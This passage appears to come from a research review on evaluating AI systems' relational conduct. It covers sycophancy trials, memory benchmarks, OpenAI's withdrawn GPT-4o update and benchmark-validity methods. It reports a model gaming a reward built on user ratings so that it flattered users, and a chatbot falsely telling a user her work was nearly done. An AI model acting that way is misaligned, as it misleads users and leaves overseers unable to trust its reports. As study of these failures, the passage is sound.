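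Participants' mood after each conversation was slightly better with the relationship-seeking versions, but this advantage shrank over the month. Those versions had no detectable effect on emotional health compared with the relationship-avoiding ones (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The interval is narrow enough to make even a fairly small benefit unlikely, so this null result is more informative than the one for exercise in the Laura trial.

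The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and 23.0% came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because random variation could put about a quarter of people in each of the four possible combinations. The comparison between randomized groups is better evidence. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

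Access to earlier conversations mostly had no effect on these outcomes, although participants noticed it. They rated the model's memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it had access and 33.0 when it didn't. But among participants whose model had no access, those with relationship-seeking versions rated it 13.2 points more personalized. A friendly manner can make a system seem to know its user better than it does, so evaluators measuring continuity should check what the system remembered instead of relying on user ratings.

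### Flattery and close relationships

A system that always takes its user's side may also change how the user sees other people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report five studies with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. They varied the style of one model, GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, while the neutral version gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Two studies added a challenging version that questioned the user's reasoning.

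The first study asked 228 people what support they wanted when facing a personal problem. They wanted more understanding and reassurance from people close to them than from AI, but valued practical information about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions. Both versions were rated similarly for information. The sycophantic one was rated higher for understanding and reassurance, the support that people in the first study had mainly wanted from friends and family.

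In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with the AI and then imagined raising it with someone they would normally confide in. After talking to the sycophantic version, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

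The fourth study followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Participants either had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of an AI, or were in a control group that had none. Participants still preferred taking personal problems to friends and family rather than to the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. Participants who used the sycophantic version also felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory of previous conversations.

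Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version (d = 0.20). A randomly chosen user of the sycophantic version would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral version about 56% of the time. The groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. The AI's style had no significant effect on emotional well-being, intellectual humility or how well participants felt others understood them.

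The result for social satisfaction is provisional because Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered it as an exploratory measure. The control group completed only the first and last surveys, so the weekly ratings compare one AI style with another and can't be used to tell whether flattery lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral version raised it. The researchers also chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help someone, which made a large effect more likely.

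Letting users pick a style may not solve the problem. In the last study, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that it had understood them best, but not more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. A relational measure based on which system people want to talk to again would score this version highest.

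### What remains when the AI is gone

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for after-effects of AI use within one session of about 15 minutes. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Half or slightly more of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

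People solved more problems than the control group while they had the AI. The table shows how they did after the AI was removed. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping a problem as a sign of giving up.

| Final three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
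| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably inflated. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken beforehand without AI, and the gap fell to 6 points. The difference in skipping was no longer significant, so the evidence for worse performance is stronger than for lower persistence.

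How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed from the start. Those who chose not to use it solved 89%, well above the control group, which had no AI either. The result therefore can't show that hints protect users from the loss.

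The control group had practiced on every earlier problem. The AI group may have done worse because they missed this practice, without losing any skill they already had. The test came immediately, so Liu and colleagues can't say whether the effect would last even a few hours.

In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, a paper from October 2026, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues set out a way to study such effects. Like Mondal and Bhardwaj, they distinguish performance with AI from change in the person, which may include biases and willingness to rely on AI as well as skills. They measure this change against a specific alternative, such as practicing alone or using a different AI tutor. For a single ability, the comparison can be simplified to

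R(h) = A(h) − B(h)

where A and B are people's average scores after the two alternatives, h is the time since the interaction ended, and R is the remaining difference.

A change in either group can change R. Suppose people score 80 after using an AI tutor and 70 after reading a textbook. Two months later, the tutor group still scores 80, but the textbook group has improved to 76, so the tutor's advantage has shrunk from 10 points to 4.

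Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues apply this approach to four earlier studies. In one, medical trainees who had received advice from a biased AI repeated its systematic error when they later worked alone, but they were also slightly more accurate on cases where the AI had been right.

A study of diagnostic learning found that people's later accuracy without AI depended on how they had received AI support. According to a reanalysis, accuracy alone can't show whether they had become better at telling cases apart or just readier to give a particular diagnosis. Signal detection theory measures the first with d′ and the second with c.

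The third study was run in high school mathematics classes. An AI tutor that gave guided help greatly improved students' practice work but had no detectable effect on a later exam without AI. The original study also reported that unrestricted AI help lowered exam results, but this finding depended on how analysts accounted for the small number of classes. Students in the same class tend to resemble each other, so a thousand students in a few classes provide much less independent evidence than a thousand separate volunteers.

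The fourth study shows that an after-effect can be good and lasting. A personalized conversation with an AI initially corrected misconceptions about psychology better than a textbook passage did. Two months later, both groups still had fewer misconceptions than people who had a neutral conversation with an AI.

### Whether partners improve together

In most of these trials, the researchers kept the system's style fixed, whereas in an ordinary working relationship both partners adjust. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works on how people and AI systems work together, including experiments, benchmarks and theory. They classed 8 as covering AI that adapts to people, 12 people who adapt to AI, and 7 adaptation in both directions. The other 23 involved no adaptation.

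Only 11 of the 50 works Moghaddam and Alipour selected observed more than one episode of interaction. At most 11 could therefore have measured whether a partnership improved from one episode to the next, and some of those may not have done so. These counts aren't rates for the whole field, because the works were selected to cover the range of mechanisms, not to represent the literature.

Measuring improvement is fairly simple, but finding its source is harder. Suppose the charity manager has to correct her assistant five times per newsletter in the first week and once in the tenth. The assistant may have learned her preferences, or she may have learned to give clearer instructions. An evaluator could have her do the next newsletter with a copy of the assistant that has no memory of her. If she then makes three corrections, her learning probably explains about two of the four fewer corrections,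 and the assistant's knowledge of her preferences explains the other two.

### Problems with long trials

People drop out of long studies. Of the 101 people who began the Laura trial, 89 finished the month and 84 completed the follow-up. In the three-week sycophancy study, 84.3% of participants with an AI completed all 12 sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between conditions, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias.

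Suppose two groups of 100 people, one of them using a friendly assistant, would each rate their assistant 5 out of 7 on average if everyone stayed, but 15 people leave each group. If those who leave the friendly assistant's group would have rated it 2, the remaining 85 average about 5.5. If those who leave the other group are typical, its average stays at 5. The friendly assistant then appears half a point better, even though dropout was equal.

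Mitchell and colleagues point out that participants who know that researchers are logging their conversations may use a chatbot differently from people who use it for their own purposes. People who volunteer for a trial may also differ from those who refuse. The trial's schedule also strongly influences how people use the chatbot. Fang and colleagues asked for at least five minutes a day, and participants averaged 5.32 minutes, with the heaviest user averaging less than 28. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a bonus for completing every session. Outside a trial, people can stop using a chatbot when they get bored, or talk to it for hours if they become attached.

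Companies can also change a model during a trial, or withdraw an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which was more than a year old when they began their experiments in January 2026.

Most outcomes in these trials are self-reports, which are hard to interpret if the AI has changed what people expect. Users of the sycophantic version may have had worse conversations with friends, or they may have started comparing those conversations with an assistant that always agrees. To find out which, researchers could have asked the friends about the same conversations, or recorded whom participants turned to when a real problem came up.

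## Usage records and surveys of users

Usage records show how people use AI systems when no trial sets their schedule. But these people also choose which system to use and what to use it for, and the records contain only their exchanges with the system. Surveys and interviews can add what people expect of AI and how they think it has affected them, although people may be wrong about its effects.

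### Ten people and an AI companion

Behnam and colleagues built RealCompanion from 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion, covering 36 to 120 days per person. The ten had used the app for their own purposes and agreed to the release. The researchers had a language model reword every message to protect the users' privacy.

In one part of the test, each item gives the tested system a message from one of these people to reply to, and lists the earlier messages that a good reply may draw on. For example, one person wrote that someone called Julian was their exact standard. The item lists a message from their first day on the app, about a crush on Julian, and one from the third day, about his hugs and smile. A language model wrote a reference reply using only these messages and the one just before, so anyone can check the reply against them.

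Synthetic memory tests usually ask questions that need a memory, so the system never has to decide whether to look for one. In a random sample of 1,169 real messages, only 3.4% needed anything from outside the current exchange. Excluding cases where what the person meant was still visible on the screen lowers the figure to 1.3%. Both figures are more likely to be too low than too high, because the checking procedure could remove links to earlier messages but not add them.

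These people sent about 30 messages on each day they used the app, so the 3.4% of messages where the reply depended on earlier conversation come to roughly one a day. The furthest message needed for those replies was typically more than 2,000 messages back.

Like PersistBench, RealCompanion tests whether a memory was worth raising. Behnam and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash ten earlier messages selected by a word search and checked whether its replies mentioned details from the past.

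| Share of replies that brought up the past | Under the label "earlier turns" | Under the label "retrieved memories" |
|---|---|---|
| Message needed something earlier | 48.5% | 62.6% |
| Message needed nothing earlier | 50.8% | 60.8% |
| Message opened a new session | 48.6% | 59.9% |

The model brought up the past about as often when it wasn't needed as when it was. It did so more often in every case when the messages were called "memories", but the two versions also listed the messages in different orders, so the label may not explain the whole increase.

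Another language model received each message with the three before it and judged whether a reply would need older context. It flagged 46 messages, of which 6 did need older context, and missed 34 others that also needed it.

The natural rate of need also affects how to interpret an improvement from adding memory. Let π be the share of messages that need something from the past, γ₁ the average gain in reply quality on those messages, and γ₀ the gain on the rest. The overall gain is

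Δ = πγ₁ + (1 − π)γ₀.

The researchers compared replies based on the last three messages with replies based on the messages each item listed. On a scale from 0 to 2, using the listed messages improved replies by 0.125 when long-term memory was needed (γ₁) and by 0.107 when it wasn't (γ₀). Only 3.4% of messages needed long-term memory (π = 0.034), so they contributed 0.004 to the average improvement, while the rest contributed about 0.104, or 96% of the total. For messages that didn't need long-term memory, the model seems to have benefited from seeing exactly the recent messages that mattered. The designers of a synthetic test where every question needs a memory (π = 1) can credit the whole gain to memory, but a company that ran the same comparison on its own users' messages couldn't.

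In a separate test, three AI agents read each person's full history and described their character and circumstances. They recovered 86% to 89% of the entries in a reference description, but more than 40% of what they wrote wasn't in it. Behnam and colleagues conclude that the agents imagined more than the people had revealed. This result is less certain than the others because a language model drafted the reference and the ten people never checked it, so some of the extra entries may be true.

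All ten people chose the same companion app, and two of them account for 73% of the messages. For three of the ten, none of the sampled messages they sent depended on earlier exchanges. Much of the conversation was small talk, so the charity manager would probably refer to earlier agreements far more often than these users did.

### Clarification and repair in chat logs

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied how people and AI systems establish that they have understood each other. It used conversations with OpenAI's models from WildChat, whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access, and from Bing Chat logs. It compared these with MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant.

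They sorted what each party did into three groups:

- Advancing acts build on something the partners have understood. Asking for a longer version of a story is a follow-up, for example.
- Disambiguating acts deal with uncertainty. One partner may ask a clarifying question, or may over-respond by giving more than the other asked for in the hope of covering what they meant.
- Addressing acts deal with a failure. A user may repair it by correcting the assistant, reformulate the request in other words, or restart in a new session.

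GPT-4o-mini labeled the messages. Three of the researchers also labeled ten conversations from each dataset, and the model's labels matched theirs reasonably well, with an average F1 of 0.75. F1 combines missed and false labels into one score, where 1 is perfect.

Users asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their turns with AI systems, while the AI systems did so in 2% of theirs. Shaikh and colleagues therefore describe language models as three times less likely to clarify than humans. However, the humans in that comparison are the models' users, and people who played assistants in the MultiWOZ dataset also clarified in only 2% of turns.

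Other differences are larger. In conversations with AI systems, users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the assistant did, compared with 1.7 times as many in conversations with human assistants. The AI systems over-responded in 45% of turns, and the human assistants in 5%. Repairs and reformulations together made up 23% of users' turns with AI and 7% with a human assistant. The requests in the datasets also differed, so the gaps don't come entirely from the assistants.

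Users were more likely to address a failure if their previous turn had also addressed one than at the start of a conversation. The chance was 30% compared with 12% in WildChat, and 32% compared with 8% in Bing Chat.

Failures could cluster in the same conversations without one causing the next. Suppose 80% of conversations involve easy requests, where 5% of turns address a failure, and 20% involve hard ones, where 40% do. Overall, 12% of first turns address a failure. Two-thirds of those turns come from hard conversations, so the next turn has about a 28% chance of addressing a failure too, even if one turn has no effect on the next. A company could still use early trouble as a warning sign, but it couldn't conclude that preventing the first failure would prevent the second.

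A failure in one session can also carry over into another. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or restating a request from the previous half hour. An evaluator who scores each session separately might count the earlier, abandoned session as a success because it ends without a complaint.

Shaikh and colleagues then trained a model to predict, from a user's message alone, how the user would respond to the next reply. They used it to select 1,740 opening requests for a benchmark called Rifts. A system should answer some of these requests directly and ask a question about others. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from random choices. They were right 96% of the time when they should answer directly, but took the appropriate initiative on only about 2% of the other requests.

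The benchmark's definition of a correct response is debatable in places. For example, it requires a clarifying question when someone asks what causes tailbone pain, but many people would be happy with a list of common causes. The forecasts behind the labels were also only modestly better than chance, so Rifts is stronger evidence that these older models rarely asked questions than evidence of when they should have.

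### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Companies also collect users' ratings, which can mislead the companies. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

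OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change and others weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example of how a useful signal can do this, each response gets one score out of 10 from the main signal and another from user ratings.

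| | Main signal | User ratings | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid response | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering response | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Neither signal has changed, but at the higher weight training favors flattery.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations showed no cause for concern, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' positive response over the testers' doubts.

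By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to the company. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test might not have helped OpenAI learn whether the model was flattering users, because it would only have measured more precisely how much they liked it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who is told that quitting their job is a brave decision can press thumbs-up within seconds, before they know how the decision turned out.

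OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking a release based on testers' judgment even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give spot checks more weight, let some volunteers try certain models early, and describe known limitations when it updates a model.

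This account comes from the company, which gives no figures for the ratings or the A/B test. The company made several changes in the same update, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The account is still good evidence that a model can please its users and pass its owner's tests while treating those users badly. This fits the later experiment in which just over half of participants chose to continue with a sycophantic AI.

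### Why people keep using a system that makes mistakes

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) give reasons to be cautious about treating continued use as a better measure than a quick rating, even though people can leave a system that doesn't help them. They studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025, nearly all of them daily chatbot users. Participants recorded short videos about their use of AI, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work.

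Most participants felt that AI had increased their agency, meaning their ability to take meaningful action and shape the world around them. Some felt better at particular tasks. Others said they thought more clearly, managed their emotions better, or dealt better with people or institutions. For example, a father in Singapore used a chatbot to learn about autism services for his son and felt better able to judge the clinicians.

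These perceived gains often mattered more to participants than the AI's mistakes. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt that AI had helped her with bigger things, including leaving a religious cult.

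Her reasons may be good, but they mean that an evaluator can't infer from her continued use that the chatbot keeps its commitments. Her continued use also doesn't show that she gained any lasting ability. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some perceived gains may be illusory or may come without new skills, and several participants worried that they were becoming dependent.

The study can't show how often mistakes drive people away, because the researchers recruited people who were still using AI every day. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot, it makes a serious mistake with 30 of them, and 20 of those 30 quit. Researchers who interview only the remaining users will meet ten people who stayed after a serious mistake. They might conclude that such mistakes hardly matter, although two-thirds of the people affected left.

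Participants whose lives were less stable tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains, while some with stable lives and strong self-confidence reported none. An analyst who compared emotional and practical conversations in a log might therefore be comparing people with different lives as well as different uses of AI. Google funded the study and employed several of its researchers, which is another reason to look for independent evidence on whether the gains are real.

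### What happens outside the record

When a conversation stops, the user may have succeeded, given up, or gone elsewhere. One of Beacock and colleagues' participants, a salesman, switched to DeepSeek when ChatGPT got stuck on a problem, but ChatGPT's record would show only that he had stopped typing.

Effects on the rest of a person's life are even harder to determine. Another participant credited a chatbot with reversing her prediabetes and getting an abusive manager fired. To check this, researchers would need her medical results and her employer's account, and they still wouldn't know what would have happened without the chatbot. Behnam and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their release terms, which forbid using RealCompanion to claim that the relationships helped or harmed anyone, because it records only that they continued.

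Researchers can fill some of these gaps by contacting people who stop using a system or asking people close to a user. In each of the three countries, Beacock and colleagues interviewed four participants together with a friend or relative, partly to find differences between what the participant reported and what others had noticed.

### What people expect of AI in a familiar role

Surveys can cover conduct that people haven't yet encountered. Reinecke and colleagues asked 432 US adults to imagine a world ten years from now that includes AI agents. Participants considered seven relationships, including teacher and student, close friends, and supervisor and assistant. Some read about two humans and others about a human and a superintelligent AI. Participants rated how far each partner should show care, exchange benefits, have authority, or behave romantically.

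To compare the two sets of ratings, the researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = maxₓ |F_H(x) − F_A(x)|

where F_H(x) is the share of people who gave a rating of x or lower for two humans, and F_A(x) is the same share for a human and an AI. D is 0 when the two sets of ratings have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap.

Some expectations were nearly the same whether or not one party was an AI. People rejected romance between teacher and student in both cases (D = 0.08), and their expectations about exchanging benefits in a long-term romantic relationship were also similar (D = 0.15). Neither difference was statistically significant, but the correction for multiple comparisons makes small differences harder to detect, so the expectations may not be identical.

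In other cases, the norms people held for relationships between humans and AI differed from those they held for the same relationships between humans. People tended to resist care and romance with AI, even in relationships where they strongly endorsed both between humans. They also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, so that a human student would have the same authority as an AI teacher. None of the relationships or the four kinds of norm matched completely or differed completely.

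These survey results matter for scoring how an AI behaves in a role. An evaluator who applied the norms for human teachers might approve of an AI tutor that refuses to give a student the answer. Many respondents might object, because they think the student should have as much say as the tutor.

But the survey is weak evidence about today's assistants. Its participants were imagining a superintelligent AI, and may have worried about giving it power in a way they wouldn't with a homework program. People may also behave differently from how they answer. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people can act as though an AI wants money while denying that it wants anything. One of Beacock and colleagues' participants called her chatbot a "big sister", a role that involves much care.

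Reinecke and colleagues propose measuring expectations first, then using ethical analysis to decide which ones designers should follow and which they should counteract, because a common expectation isn't necessarily a good standard. When a student wants equal authority with a tutor, that may be a sensible protection against the tutor's mistakes, or it may just get them the answers before they have learned anything. Asking more students wouldn't settle this. Researchers could instead randomly assign students to a tutor that gives answers on request or one that can insist on an attempt first, then compare how well the students do later without a tutor.

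## Whether relational scores measure something that task scores miss

If evaluators rank 30 assistants by how well they keep agreements and get nearly the same order as on a mathematics benchmark, the agreement test may be an expensive way to measure general capability. A relational score may instead mostly reflect a quirk of the test or how much people like the assistant.

Evaluators can check for these problems by comparing correlations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of mathematics benchmarks, which should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and less with a benchmark of history trivia (discriminant validity). Likewise, two tests of repair should correlate more with each other than with a mathematics test.

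*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which reasoning scores should be uncorrelated with theoretically distinct capabilities such as social intelligence. Relational measures should not be required to have zero correlation with reasoning scores, because working out what a partner has misunderstood takes reasoning.

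### Correlating a score with general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether AI safety benchmarks were measuring general capability under another name. Their method has three steps:

1. Score a set of models on several capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores on which the models differ most. This sum is each model's capability score.
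3. Calculate the rank correlation, across models, between the capability score and the safety benchmark.

For 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, the weighted sum captured 70.8% of the variance. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlated with them about as strongly was hardly distinct. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 0.40 low.

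| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Better replies to multi-turn questions | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer the model's replies | 0.62 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday ethical norms | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −0.67 |

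MT-Bench is the closest of these to a relational measure, but its scores correlated with capability, so a multi-turn format alone does not make a test distinct from capability benchmarks. Scores for knowledge of ethical norms also correlated with capability, while scores on the two tests of conduct did not. NormGym's gap between finishing a task and finishing it without breaking a norm fits this pattern, but Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that any test of conduct is distinct without checking whether its scores correlate with capability.

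The sycophancy score's strong negative correlation with capability (−0.67) meant that a developer couldn't pass off a more capable model as a less sycophantic one, which was Ren and colleagues' concern. But someone who knew a model's capability could still predict its sycophancy score about as well as if the correlation had been +0.67. Whether a relational test adds information therefore depends on the size of the correlation, regardless of its sign.

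To apply the method to a relational measure, evaluators would score the same models on the relational test and compute a capability score from tasks that involve no partner. If the capability score included interactive tests, evaluators would partly be comparing the relational test with itself.

### Thirty-seven behaviors under pressure

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, February 2026) comes close to this. It tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including sycophancy, accepting correction and coordinating with other agents. In one scenario, a model criticizes a flawed business plan and the user responds by claiming experience at a startup accelerator. To pass, the model must maintain its criticism unless the user offers evidence. Some scenarios continue with a harder message only if the model has started to give way.

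Models that did well on one behavior usually did well on others. One component explained 60.2% of the variance in scores, and the next explained 7.8%. For the 19 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general capability, the first component had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. The index therefore explained about 52% of the variance in that component (0.72 squared) and left nearly half unexplained.

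With only 19 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.88, so the shared variance could be from 16% to 78%. The unexplained variance doesn't necessarily reflect good conduct either. Petrova and Burden suggest that the behaviors may occur together because developers apply similar safety training to all of them.

The automated judge is another possible explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 scored all 37 behaviors, so if it was biased toward cautious replies, a cautious model would score higher on every one. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.84, but it often identified different faults than people did in the same conversation. Its F1 for identifying faults was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement.

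The scores might also be more useful for choosing among leading models than the overall correlation suggests, because those models differ less in capability. If their capability scores were half as spread out as the whole group's, and the relationship otherwise stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.72 to about 0.46, and capability would be a much weaker guide to which model behaved best.

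### How measurement error makes a test look distinct

Random error lowers correlations, so an unreliable relational test can appear to measure something new. The standard correction is

r_corrected = r_observed / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Suppose relational and task scores correlate at 0.60, and their reliabilities are 0.60 and 0.90 respectively. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to 0.60 / √0.54, or about 0.82, and the shared variance from 36% to about 67%. Even if the two tests measured exactly the same thing, their observed correlation would be only about 0.73.

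Evaluators can check the correction by making the relational test longer. Doubling its length with equally good items would raise its reliability from 0.60 to 0.75, and the observed correlation should rise from 0.60 to about 0.67. If the correlation stays at 0.60, the original correction was probably too large.

The corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliability estimate. It would be 0.89 with a relational reliability of 0.50, and 0.73 with a reliability of 0.75. The formula also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the same automated judge scores both tests and gives long answers higher scores, this shared bias raises the correlation, and the formula doesn't correct for the bias.

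### Likeability and the method of scoring

In the Hanabi experiment, people strongly preferred one partner although the team scores did not differ significantly. A relational score based on participants' ratings could easily reflect this kind of preference. Evaluators can test whether it does by varying an assistant's manner and its conduct separately.

| Average relational score out of 10 (invented) | Keeps agreements | Breaks agreements |
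|---|---|---|
| Warm manner | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Brusque manner | 6.0 | 5.0 |

In this example, a warm manner adds 2.5 points and keeping agreements adds only 1. The warm assistant that breaks its agreements scores higher than the brusque one that keeps them, so the score mostly measures likeability.

A test's scoring format can affect its results more than its subject does. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. They examined whether two benchmarks ranked models more alike when they were meant to measure the same concept or when they used the same scoring format.

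When Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks scored by an automated judge with all the others, a shared format strongly predicted similar rankings (coefficient 0.526), but a shared concept did not (−0.058). When they split the other benchmarks into multiple choice and exact match, a shared concept did predict similar rankings, but half as strongly as a shared format (0.138 compared with 0.275). All of these benchmarks were single-turn, but relational tests may also produce similar rankings because they share a format, since so many of them use automated judges.

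Some of the benchmarks measured something distinct. Researchers designed over-refusal tests, which check whether a model rejects harmless requests, because tests of whether it refuses harmful ones couldn't detect excessive caution. Models that scored well on one kind of test tended to score badly on the other, as expected if the two measure opposite mistakes. A relational test could likewise target a specific failure, such as asking for confirmation too often.

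Desai and colleagues also offer a way to check whether a benchmark has the wrong label:

relabeling statistic = mean |correlation with tests of the suspected concept| − mean |correlation with tests of the stated concept|

If a new repair test had an average correlation of 0.65 with reasoning tests and 0.45 with other repair tests, the statistic would be the difference, +0.20, and the test would probably belong with reasoning. In a comparison of reasoning with bias, the statistic was +0.15 for BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. A model might wrongly choose John because of a stereotype, or because it fails to recognize that the passage doesn't answer the question.

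Evaluators need at least two methods for each construct to separate what a test measures from how they score it. Suppose an automated judge's ratings of repair correlate at 0.80 with its ratings of honesty, but at only 0.35 with a program's count of repeated corrections. The judge is then probably scoring a general impression of the assistant.

### Removing the effect of size and release date

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so a relational score and a task score can correlate without either depending on the other. Kearns argues that researchers should model size explicitly, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which size affects capabilities, and capabilities affect scores. In simplified form,

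f = βs + u

x = Lf + e

where s is the model's size, f its capabilities and x its benchmark scores. The weights β and L describe how strongly each level affects the next, u is the part of capability that size doesn't explain, and e is measurement error.

Kearns fitted the model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. An ordinary factor analysis of these results had produced a dominant factor that seemed mainly to reflect the size of the language models tested. Kearns's model removed this factor and predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

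A simpler calculation shows how much difference size can make. Suppose relational and task scores have a correlation of 0.60, and their correlations with size are 0.60 and 0.80. Among models of the same size, the correlation between them would be

(0.60 − 0.60 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.80²)) = 0.25.

The relational test now looks much more distinct. A researcher studying what makes a model cooperative may want to remove the effect of size, but a company choosing between a large model and a small one doesn't need to, because size is part of what it is choosing.

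Developers often don't publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release date instead when analyzing a public leaderboard captured in July 2026. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Zhu points out that newer models are better in many ways, so adjusting for date removes real progress as well as coincidence.

### Predicting an outcome beyond the task score

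A relational score can correlate strongly with a task score and still be useful if it improves predictions. Suppose task scores have a correlation of 0.50 with a later outcome, such as whether people finish their projects, relational scores have a correlation of 0.45 with it, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.60 with each other. The task score alone explains 0.50², or 25%, of the variance in the outcome. Both scores together explain

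R² = (r_T² + r_R² − 2 r_T r_R r_TR) / (1 − r_TR²)

= (0.25 + 0.2025 − 0.27) / 0.64 ≈ 0.285.

The relational score therefore adds about 3.5 percentage points of explained variance. On its own it would explain about 20%, but most of that overlaps with what the task score already explains. Researchers would need about 160 independent observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

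Adding a relational score to a task score can improve predictions even if both measure the same ability. Suppose two tests of the same ability each have a reliability of 0.60, and the ability correlates at 0.55 with the outcome. One test explains about 18% of the variance, and both together explain about 23%, because averaging two noisy tests reduces the error. Evaluators should therefore check whether adding a relational test improves predictions more than adding a second task test does.

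Zhu ran a related check on four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work. One of them belongs to the τ-bench family of customer-service tests. In the 96 model configurations with complete results, these benchmarks did not form a separate factor. However, three general factors predicted scores on a held-out economic benchmark better than a single factor did, reducing the squared error by 0.037 with scores scaled to a variance of 1. The single factor predicted better when Zhu used another type of statistical model.

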